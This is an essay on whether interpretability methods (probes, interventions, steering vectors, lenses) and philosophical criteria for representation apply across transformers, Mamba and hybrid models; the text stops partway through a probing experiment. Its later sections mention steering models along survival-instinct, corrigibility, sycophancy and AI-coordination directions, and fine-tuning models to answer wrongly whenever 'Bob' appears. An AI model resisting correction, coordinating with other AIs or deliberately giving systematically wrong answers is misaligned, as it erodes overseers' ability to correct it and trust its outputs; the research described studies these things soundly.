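# Do the criteria for finding internal representations in neural networks hold across architectures?

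## What do transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids hold inside while they run?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Many of its findings take the form "the network represents X", where X might be the topic of a text, the truth of a statement or a point of grammar. Researchers usually support such a claim by showing that they can read X off the network's internal activity and that, when they change that activity, the output changes to match. They developed most current methods on one architecture, the transformer, which underlies most of today's language models. (An architecture is the fixed design of a network, meaning its parts and how they pass information to one another.) Other architectures store information in other places, so the methods, and the standards of proof that go with them, may not carry over.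 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists whether they do as an open problem.

Verb agreement in English is a simple example, as in "the author is happy" and "the authors are happy". *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) examined how BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, chooses the right verb form. BERT computes a list of 768 numbers for every word at each of its 12 layers. Hao and Linzen trained a small classifier to tell from these numbers whether the subject was singular or plural, found the directions that separate the two cases, and moved the numbers to the opposite side. BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time before the change, and chose wrongly 84.6% of the time after a change at layer 8.

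A researcher could run the same procedure on a recurrent language model such as Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023) proposed as a rival to the transformer. Mamba also computes a list of numbers for every word at every layer, so the classifier will run on those lists without modification. But Mamba carries the earlier part of the sentence forward in a separate store that BERT lacks, and a classifier trained on the per-word lists does not examine that store. If the classifier fails, the network may hold no trace of the subject's number, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Hao and Linzen acknowledge a version of this problem even within BERT, where their method can show that the network uses an encoding of this kind but cannot show that it doesn't.

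### Where the earlier words go

The lists of numbers are activations, the values that a part of the network holds while it processes an input. Treating 768 numbers as a vector, a point in a space of 768 dimensions, is useful because "plural" can then be a direction in that space.

To predict "bark" rather than "barks" after "The dogs near the gate", a network needs information retained from "dogs", because the nearest noun, "gate", is singular. Networks split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, "dogs" is three tokens before "gate".

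A transformer starts with one vector per token, and each layer adds its output to that vector: $r_{l+1} = r_l + F_l(r_l)$, where $r_l$ enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is whatever the layer computes. This running total is called the residual stream. Only attention moves information between tokens, so without it the vector at "gate" would hold nothing about dogs. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. At "gate" it compares the query with the keys of all five tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the values to update the residual stream. A transformer that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, so "dogs" keeps its own entry however long the sentence runs. BERT, which sees the whole sentence at once, attends in both directions. A transformer's accuracy can depend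 on the link between two particular tokens. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a pilot with a two-layer transformer trained on agreement sentences, in which masking the single attention link from subject to verb made accuracy collapse in three training runs.

A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size instead of such a list. It updates this state at every token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new input and $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token. By the end of "gate", the network has overwritten its state five times, and it keeps information about "dogs" only to the extent that those updates preserved it.

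How far that is depends on $f$. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao derive, the update is $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where the gate $g_t$ is between 0 and 1. If the gate were 0.5 for every token, "dogs" would make up about 6% of the state after "gate", and "gate" itself 50%. If the gate were 0.9 at "dogs" and 0.1 for the next three tokens, "dogs" would make up about 66%. Mamba computes its gates from the input, so they can vary between tokens in this way. Earlier state-space models (modern recurrent networks whose update is linear in the previous state) applied the same update to every token. On a task where the network must copy out certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler, a layer with a fixed update reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same design with an input-dependent update reached 97.0%.

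Mamba also stacks its blocks along a residual stream, as a transformer does. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account of one block. The block copies the residual stream and computes an output gate and a second signal from the copy. The second signal passes through a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it. The result updates the state and helps determine what the block reads out of it. The block multiplies this readout by the output gate and adds the product to the residual stream. In the example sentence, the convolution at "gate" reaches back just far enough to include "dogs". With one more word between them, a single layer would have to rely on its state to carry information from "dogs" to "gate". Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, is similar. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as a short local memory followed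 by a linear update, in which an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the old state. In Mamba-2 the state is a matrix, with its own rules for writing and reading.

Keeping information about every earlier token takes more memory but helps a model look things up, as a comparison in *Hymba* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows. A transformer and a Mamba model, with 300 million parameters each, were trained on the same amount of text. At a length of about 8,000 tokens, the transformer's cache took up 414.7 megabytes and Mamba's took up 1.9. The two scored similarly on tests of commonsense reasoning, at 44.1% and 43.0%. On tests that require looking something up in the earlier text, the transformer scored 40.0% and Mamba 19.2%.

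Numbers like these led researchers to build hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes Zamba2, which runs the two kinds in sequence. Its 1.2-billion-parameter version has 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025). The attention layers share weights, but each call to them fills its own cache. Hymba runs both kinds side by side. Each of its 32 layers has 25 attention heads (separate attention units) and one Mamba head, and averages their rescaled outputs. Most of Hymba's attention covers only a window of recent tokens, which leaves much of the distant context to the Mamba heads.

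*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares such designs on questions including what information a model keeps from the past, in what form, and how the model reads it. The answers for the designs above are as follows.

| Design | Where earlier tokens leave their mark | Shape of that memory | How the current token draws on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Keys and values in each attention layer | One entry per token; grows with the text | A query weighs the stored entries by how well their keys match |
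| Mamba | A state in each layer, plus a short convolution window | Fixed size, whatever the length of the text | A readout that depends on the current token acts on the whole state |
| Hybrid | Both kinds of memory | A fixed part and a part with separate entries | Both ways, in different layers (Zamba2) or within one layer (Hymba) |

Hybrids are now common, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among those released. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent and the other 24 select up to 2,048 earlier positions to attend to. The K3 design also changes the residual stream. A plain residual stream adds up every layer's output with equal weight, but K3 retrieves selectively from earlier layers, according to its developer, Kimi (2026).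 A method that assumes a plain sum may therefore need adjusting for K3, for reasons unrelated to recurrence.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that the two memories in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the KV cache and the recurrent state, hold different kinds of information, rather than duplicating each other or dividing the context into recent and distant past. The experimenters let each model process a context, discarded one of the memories, and then asked a question. With only the KV cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an item from a small dictionary or list; with only the recurrent state, they got nothing right. For an instruction such as "answer only in French", the models kept 70–80% of their normal performance with only the state and about 1% with only the cache. Part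 of each drop could be an artefact, because the models were never trained with a memory missing. The experimenters therefore also paired the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the first context and its language from the second.

### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard linear form $P(\text{singular}) = \sigma(\theta^\top r + b)$, where $r$ is the activation, $\theta$ is a direction that the probe learns from labelled examples, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had earlier probed for number in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. On sentences where the LSTM chose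 the right verb form, probes on the second layer's output and memory cell were correct 90% and 91% of the time, against 62% and 65% where it chose the wrong one. A probe trained at one point in the sentence did not always work at another. Probes trained at the subject did badly on the words between the subject and the verb, but probes trained on those in-between words worked on one another's activations. The LSTM seems to represent number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. Probing Mamba therefore means choosing a point in the sentence as well as a part of the network.

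An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see what happens to the output. Lasri and colleagues remove the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction, train a new probe on the remainder, and repeat until they can no longer extract the property. Hao and Linzen collect $k$ such directions $b_j$, measure the vector's coordinate $\lambda_j$ along each, and compute $\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$. With $\alpha = 1$ the information is removed and verb choice should fall to chance; with $\alpha = 2$ the coordinates change sign and the choice should reverse. The figures for BERT above come from $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, applied at all positions in the sentence. At the subject's position alone, the same change left BERT 57.5% correct, because in many sentences other words also carried the information by layer 8. To check for side effects, Hao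 and Linzen also applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs. It did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas the same operation along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8.

Another common intervention replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. An experimenter runs the network on "The dogs near the gate" and on "The dog near the gate", copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the predicted verb changes from "barks" to "bark". In the agreement pilot of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use*, replacing an activation right after the decisive attention step recovered the entire difference between the two verb forms, while replacing one before the first layer recovered none of it. Wang, Tse and Zhu instead replace a head's output with its mean over many prompts,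 because setting it to zero may push the network outside its normal operating range. The exchange of caches in hybrids applies the same operation to a whole memory.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, compute it from pairs of prompts that contain the same two-choice question, one with the answer that matches a behaviour and the other with the answer that goes against it. The vector is the difference between the average activations, $E[h_l \mid z] - E[h_l \mid \neg z]$, where $z$ stands for the behaviour. They then multiply it by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and add it to the residual stream. The formula works just as well with the recurrent state in place of $h_l$. Successful steering shows that the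 direction can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction without steering, because a large enough change to the activations may affect the output through computations the network seldom uses.

The fourth tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary, $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is the amount of each direction present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of these amounts, so most of them are zero for any one input. In *Towards Universality*, the dictionary has 24,576 items for activations of 768 numbers. Researchers call the items features and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it; a feature might respond to plural subjects, for example. Sparse autoencoders are useful for comparing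 architectures because they can decompose Mamba's residual stream, whereas Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the individual neurons that earlier studies matched between networks. The dictionary only describes activations, so testing whether a feature affects the network's behaviour requires an intervention.

### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning papers call almost any intermediate activation a "representation". Lasri and colleagues, for instance, use "hidden representations" for the vectors BERT produces at each position and layer. In this loose sense, even a network with random weights has representations, and Mamba's state is a representation by definition.

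We use "representation" in the strict sense when we explain a network's behavior. If we say that a network produced "bark" because it represented the subject as plural, we are claiming that there is a vehicle (some direction at some layer), a content (that the subject is plural) and a reader (the later parts of the network that take in the vehicle and act on it). That claim can be false even if a probe can extract the subject's number. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding spurious if an outsider can extract the property from it but the model doesn't use it, and functional if the model relies on it for its predictions. Philosophers ask for more than use, for example that the state can misrepresent things.

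The hybrids of Afendulev and colleagues show the gap between the two senses. A model that has kept only its KV cache can name the language it was told to use, but it answers ordinary questions in English. In the loose sense, the cache contains a representation of the instruction. In the strict sense, whether it does depends on the task, because the model uses the cached instruction to answer questions about it but not to follow it. Afendulev and colleagues trained no probes on either memory, and they limit their claim to what each one drives. A probe on the cache would very likely find the language there, since the model can name it, but that would not explain why the model answers in English.

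## What must an internal state do to count as a representation?

Philosophers of cognitive science have worked on this question for decades, mostly with animals and people in mind. Their notion of a representation is close to the strict sense. The encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. Researchers postulate them to explain how the system performs a task.

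### Vehicle and content

In a street map, the vehicle is the ink on the paper and the content is the layout of the streets. When BERT represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the vehicle is a set of directions in the word vectors.

Only the vehicle of a representation, the state that carries its content, has causal effects. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for national income, imports and tax, but they affect one another only through the physical behavior of the water. Likewise, a complete list of the multiplications and additions in BERT would contain nothing about plural subjects. We refer to content to explain how BERT gets the verb right across so many different sentences, which the list doesn't make clear.

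Interpretability papers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses in a well-known paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues. Features are vehicles where the paper describes weights connecting them, and contents where it describes neurons detecting dog-related features such as heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this ambiguity hides two separate lines of research, one into what a model represents and one into which parts of it do the representing. Comparing architectures requires separating vehicle from content, because a transformer and a Mamba model could represent the same content, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, in different vehicles, the transformer in its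 KV cache and the Mamba model in its recurrent state.

### Why correlation is too cheap

An obvious way to assign content is to find out what a vehicle correlates with. On Shea's broad definition, an item in state $F$ carries correlational information about something else being in state $G$ if $P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$. Any increase or decrease in probability counts, however small.

Almost everything carries information in this sense. Shea describes a simple robot that moves along a workbench until it reaches a charging point. One of its components, $r$, varies with the robot's position. It also correlates with the activity of the robot's sensors and, if light falls on the bench from one side, with brightness. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that if carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent how excited they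 are, and causes would represent their effects just as effects would represent their causes.

Neural networks make the problem worse, because every layer computes its activations from the input and so carries information about it. The philosopher William Ramsey criticized the use of "representation" for any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output. He called this "an utterly vacuous outlook" (quoted in Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*).

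A state that correlates with something and also has a causal role may still not represent it. In another of Ramsey's examples, which Shea takes up, pulling a rifle's trigger moves the firing pin, which fires the bullet. This causal chain already explains the shot, so saying that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger adds nothing. Shea therefore requires that attributing content to a system explain its behaviour better than we could without it.

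### Success and failure at a task

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many philosophers accept and restates them for neural networks. The set-up divides a network in two. The upstream part turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the downstream part, the reader, turns $h(s)$ into an output. A task $D$ is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and $h(D)$ is the pattern of activations over all those inputs. The pattern represents a property $Z$ if it meets three criteria:

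- **Information:** $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform task $D$.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in $D$.

Harding motivates the three criteria with an imagined case in which BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation could be right only if some activation can mark a noun as a verb and the rest of the network then treats the word as one. Interpretability researchers have begun to adopt the criteria, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses them to say when activations qualify as representations. Harding is more cautious and calls them building blocks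 for a theory. That caution seems right, since a rifle's firing pin arguably meets all three criteria even though it doesn't seem to represent anything. It carries information about the trigger, the rifle uses that information, and a worn pin could slip when nobody has pulled the trigger.

Harding draws most on Shea's theory, which explains a system's success by correct representation and its failure by misrepresentation. A rat, for example, finds its way back to food in a maze because it correctly represents where it is and where the food is. The theory needs a standard for success and failure, since a spider swept away by a river is not failing at a task the way a lost rat is. Shea takes this standard from what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. Egan, reviewing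 Shea's book, condenses the rest of the theory into two conditions. The internal state must stand in an exploitable relation to whatever matters for the function, and the system must process the state by an algorithm that is crucial to performing the function.

This lets Shea choose among the robot's many correlations. The correlation between $r$ and position helps explain directly how the robot reaches the charger, while the correlation between $r$ and brightness helps only if we add that brightness varies with position, so the brightness correlation does not determine the content. "Charging point" and "place worth reaching" still fit the robot's states equally well, and Shea accepts that nothing determines which is correct.

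Trained networks suit this theory in one respect, since training is a well-documented process of selection with an explicit measure of success. But it is less clear which task the training selected for. Harding notes that language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives. The first version of *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adds that researchers may want to explain tasks for which nobody optimised the model. BERT, for example, learned verb agreement by training on masked words. In a reply to critics, Shea addresses Egan's more basic objection that contents explain nothing under this theory, which would defeat the theory's main purpose.

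### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman proposes that an internal state $R$ of a system $S$ represents a property $z$ if four conditions hold:

- **Information:** $R$ carries information about $z$.
- **Exploitability:** $S$ can exploit this information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables $S$'s robust $z$-related behaviour.
- **Role:** $R$ plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

A state that meets all four conditions counts as a representation. Yetman takes no position on whether all four are necessary, so a state that fails one might still be a representation.

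"Information" here means mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average surprise at learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. If smoke had nothing to do with fire, learning whether there was a fire would be just as surprising after seeing smoke, and $I(X,Y)$ would be zero. Any value above zero meets the condition.

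Yetman explains the other three with a map of Toronto. A person who can navigate with the map can exploit its information about the streets. If the map could only be used to soak up spilled milk, it would still contain that information, but the information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but its owner's behaviour is unrelated to the ink, so the map does not represent the ink. "Robust" means that the behaviour would persist under small changes in the circumstances, including changes that never happen.

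One transformer comes close to meeting all four conditions. Li and colleagues trained it on move lists from the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or a board. Yetman reports that after retraining on data with a quarter of the game tree missing, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that probes of the network's activations identified whether a square was black, white or empty with 1.7% error, and that editing the activations changed the predicted moves to fit the edited board.

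Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman thinks that an attribution limited to one route would lose this generality. The hybrid models studied by Afendulev and colleagues are an awkward case for this view. With only their KV cache, they could name the language they had been told to use but did not answer in it. Harding's task-specific account fits that result better, although a model missing half its memory is not working normally.

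### Does a representation have to be able to go wrong?

Yetman rejects a misrepresentation condition. Suppose someone holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round and follows it consistently. They will get lost every time. The same map can produce reliable success or failure, depending on the procedure for using it. If representations had to explain success, we would have to say that the person who gets lost has no map, which Yetman finds obviously false. Now suppose a map gets everything wrong except the highways. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains anything on its own.

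These examples do undermine the first version of Harding's paper, in which Harding wrote that "it is precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure on a particular input". In the revised version, Harding treats misrepresentation as one source of failure among others and says that it typically, though not always, makes performance worse. Harding can therefore accept both of Yetman's stories.

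Harding can also reply that the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Both of Yetman's maps meet it, and the second does misrepresent the side streets. A counterexample would have to be a representation that could not be wrong. In a footnote, Yetman suggests knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But this may only reflect when we are willing to use the word "know". Harding's criteria also concern components of a system, such as a pattern of activations, not the mental states of a whole person.

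In practice the criterion is most useful for deciding what a state represents. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to these outlets. If we say that it represents faces, its response to outlets is an error, and we can explain why people make the mistake. If we say that it represents "a face or something that looks like one", we can't explain the mistake, because that content is broad enough to make every response correct.

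### Structure, belief and levels of use

Structural correspondence, as well as correlation, can link a vehicle to its content. On a map, for example, distances between marks correspond to distances between places. On structural theories, a set of vehicles represents a domain because the relations among the vehicles match those among the things represented. Yetman treats such a correspondence as another way of carrying information. Shea argues that exploiting structure cannot be reduced to exploiting correlation, and counts a correspondence as representational only if it helps explain how the system performs its task.

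Patel and Pavlick looked for such structure in GPT-3's knowledge of colours. They gave the model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which changed every code but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. With randomly shuffled codes it was 13%. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence of an underlying colour space. But the experiment measured only answers, so it does not show which vehicles carry the structure. It also illustrates a weakness of structural theories that Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge. The original and rotated codes have the same structure, so structure alone cannot determine which code stands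 for which colour, and the model had to rely on the examples in the prompt for that.

Belief is a more demanding case. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal marker of truth would deserve to be called a belief. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marker should be right about claims on which we expect the model to hold true beliefs.
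- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, and rephrasing a claim should not change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the marker when it works out what to produce.

Accuracy alone is not enough for an internal state to count as a representation. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, and their accuracy fell to 40–60% when the statements included negations. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Harding's misrepresentation criterion is not needed as a separate test here, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

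Baker and colleagues sort existing definitions of representation into three levels. At the first, a representation is any internal state that carries information. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. The second level, for instance, explains what the early stages of vision achieve. Processing cannot add information about an object to what the retina supplies, but it can put that information into a form that a simple decoder can read.

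Error also means something different at each level. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which flip the image, will reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object's location as before, so nothing counts as an error at the first level. At the second level, a state may be wrong relative to an assumed goal or decoder. At the third, researchers can trace a particular error to the state that caused it, or find that the state was correct and the system misused it.

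### One network, two units

A very small network shows how far these accounts differ. It takes phrases such as "Three dogs near the gate" as input and outputs either "bark" or "barks". Half the phrases have one dog, and the rest have two, three or four. For both singular and plural subjects, the last noun matches the subject in number in 90% of phrases and differs in the other 10%, as in "One dog near the gates".

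Unit A receives only the last noun. Its value is +1 if that noun is plural and −1 if it is singular. The network outputs "bark" when A is positive, so it is right 90% of the time. Unit B receives only the number word, and its value is the number of dogs. During training, a second output used B to give the count. The engineers have since deleted that output, so nothing uses B any more.

The subject is as likely to be singular as plural, so its grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing A reduces this to 0.47 bits, so A carries 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number. B carries the full 1 bit. A linear probe would read the number from B without error and from A with 90% accuracy. A researcher who relied on probes would therefore pick B, even though B has no effect on the verb.

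| Account | Does A represent that the subject is plural? | Does B? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: information | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues: usable format | Yes | Yes for a linear probe, no for the verb output |
| Baker and colleagues: actual use | Yes | No |
| Harding | Yes | No, nothing uses it |
| Shea | Yes, if 90% is robust enough | No, it plays no part in choosing the verb |
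| Yetman | Probably not shown; A meets the conditions for the last noun | Not shown |
| Structural correspondence alone | Two values have too little structure to tell | It mirrors the order of the counts |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Good on use, poor on coherence | Good on everything except use |

The disagreement over A is about what it represents. A tracks the number of the last noun perfectly, and tracks the number of the subject only through the last noun. On Shea's theory, A represents the number of the subject, because the network's task is to match the verb to the subject. A's correlation with the last noun explains the network's success only if we add that the two nouns usually agree in number, just as brightness explained the robot's success only if we added a fact about the bench. On this theory, when the network produces "One dog near the gates bark", A has misrepresented a singular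 subject as plural.

Yetman's conditions favour the last noun as what A represents. Adding an "s" to "gate" can change the verb, so the network responds robustly to the last noun but not to the subject. On this reading, A represents the last noun correctly even in the faulty sentence, and the network's mistake is using that noun to choose the verb. Harding's criteria seem to allow A to represent either noun, since it carries usable information about both and could in principle misrepresent both.

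Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to claims, so we treat each unit as marking the claim that there is more than one dog. "One dog near the gates" and "Near the gates, one dog" describe the same scene, but A is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. B is 1 for both. B would be a good candidate for a belief if the network used it, but the network doesn't.

Suppose someone reverses the connection from A to the output, so that the network chooses the wrong verb nine times out of ten. On Yetman's account, A still represents whatever it did before. Baker and colleagues would have reason to call this a misuse of A. Harding calls a representation incorrect if, "when interacted with in the usual way", it leads the reader to treat an input as having a property that it lacks. If the usual way is the one from training, A is as accurate as before and the error lies in the reader. If it is the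 present way, A now misrepresents most sentences, although A itself has not changed. A probe on A would give the same result before and after the reversal.

### Usable by whom?

These accounts define information, use and role without naming an architecture or mentioning layers, tokens or attention. Harding sometimes limits the discussion to large transformers but intends the arguments to apply to many kinds of network. Yetman's "system" may be a computer, a human or a fish.

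Representations depend on a reader, and architectures differ in their readers. If the engineers restored the counting output, B would again represent the number of dogs for the purpose of counting, even though B itself had not changed. Baker and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted file: one could say it represents its original contents only for someone with the key. They warn that researchers routinely apply a linear decoder to both brains and artificial networks, even though different systems may use different formats. Mamba's readout depends on the current token, so information available at one token may not be available at the next. A linear probe trained on Mamba's state tests what that probe can extract, but Mamba may have no component that reads the state in the same way.

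Uniformity also depends on the researcher. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that what counts as a uniform representation varies with the available decoding methods. If those methods work better on transformers, a transformer will look more uniform than a recurrent network that tracks the truth equally well. Harding also proposes experimental tests of the three criteria, which use probes in place of the reader, so their neutrality across architectures depends on whether the probes resemble each network's actual readers.

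## Do steering, lenses and truth probes work on recurrent language models?

Paulo and colleagues tested whether three techniques designed for transformers also work on recurrent language models. They repeated the original experiments, changing as little as possible, on Mamba and on RWKV, whose fifth version keeps a set of matrices as its state. Their fairest comparison is between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size, because both were trained on the same text collection and then received the same chat training. RWKV-v5 and the transformer Llama-2-7b-chat are alike mainly in size, so differences between them are harder to attribute to architecture.

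### Steering the residual stream and the state

Paulo and colleagues built their steering vectors from activations at the answer letter, "A" or "B", for seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One corrigibility question is whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang.

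Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Both figures come from the layer where steering worked best, usually a middle layer. Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. It had less effect on some behaviours in RWKV-v5 than in Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV-v5 were more consistent from layer to layer.

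The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 may have little to do with recurrence. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the activations used to build the steering vector, and steering success changed substantially. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. The best point could differ between Mamba and a transformer, but Paulo and colleagues used the same one for both.

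These results show that later parts of a recurrent network can respond to directions in its residual stream. As with any steering, this is only weak evidence that the use criterion is met. The results also provide a little evidence about content, because a vector built from hallucination prompts shifts hallucination in the expected direction.

Paulo and colleagues then applied the same formula to the recurrent state, and it worked in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but always less than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest this is because the network computes its state from the residual stream, so editing the stream already changes the state. If so, the two edits may change the same representation at two stages of the computation, and the success of both would be poor evidence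 that there are two separate representations.

Steering through the state did have one advantage, which is that the vector could be added just once, before the response, instead of at every token as the model writes. Paulo and colleagues tested this on RWKV-v5. They made a vector by subtracting the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French", and the model wrote its whole story about dogs in French. This fits what Afendulev and colleagues found in their hybrids, where the recurrent state carried the language of the answer. A stronger vector for the style of a text message reduced the story to "U ok?", which matches the style but drops the subject. These are single examples, so they illustrate what state steering can do but not how reliably it does it.

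### What the lenses need

A lens translates an activation in the middle of a network into words. Lenses have produced some well-known findings about transformers. For example, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) mentions that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce the target language.

The simplest version, the logit lens, relies on the residual stream being a running total. The network takes the vector $h_l$ at layer $l$ plus the outputs $F_{l'}(h_{l'})$ of the remaining layers, normalises the sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

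$$f(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_l + \sum_{l'=l}^{L} F_{l'}(h_{l'})\Big] W_U$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum, as if the network stopped at layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\, W_U$$

Earlier layers may use a somewhat different code from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer, trained so that the lens's predictions match the network's final output:

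$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

These formulas don't refer to attention. They require only that each layer normalise its input and add its output to a running total, as the layers of Mamba, RWKV and most recent transformers do. By this standard, Mamba suits the lenses better than the original 2017 transformer, which normalised after the addition instead. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), the extended version of the study, points out this difference and notes that it is unclear whether the reasoning behind the lenses applies to the original transformer.

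Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba's early layers were an exception to the general similarity. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. In the first few layers, the residual stream still consists mostly of the current token's vector, so multiplying it by $W_U$ gives that token the highest score, and the lens returns it instead of a guess at the next token. RWKV-v4 is also recurrent but has separate matrices, and its logit lens did much better in the early layers. The likely cause is therefore the shared matrix, which a transformer could also have. Someone who compared only Mamba with a transformer could easily have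 attributed the poor early results to recurrence.

Lenses provide evidence about the information criterion, but only for information about upcoming words. The logit lens has an advantage over an ordinary probe because it decodes $h_l$ with the network's own output layer. But the layer right after $h_l$ processes it differently, and the lens doesn't show how.

### Alice, Bob and the truth

In the third experiment, Paulo and colleagues tested whether a probe can find the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, judging sentiment and doing arithmetic, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only easy questions with "Alice", and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

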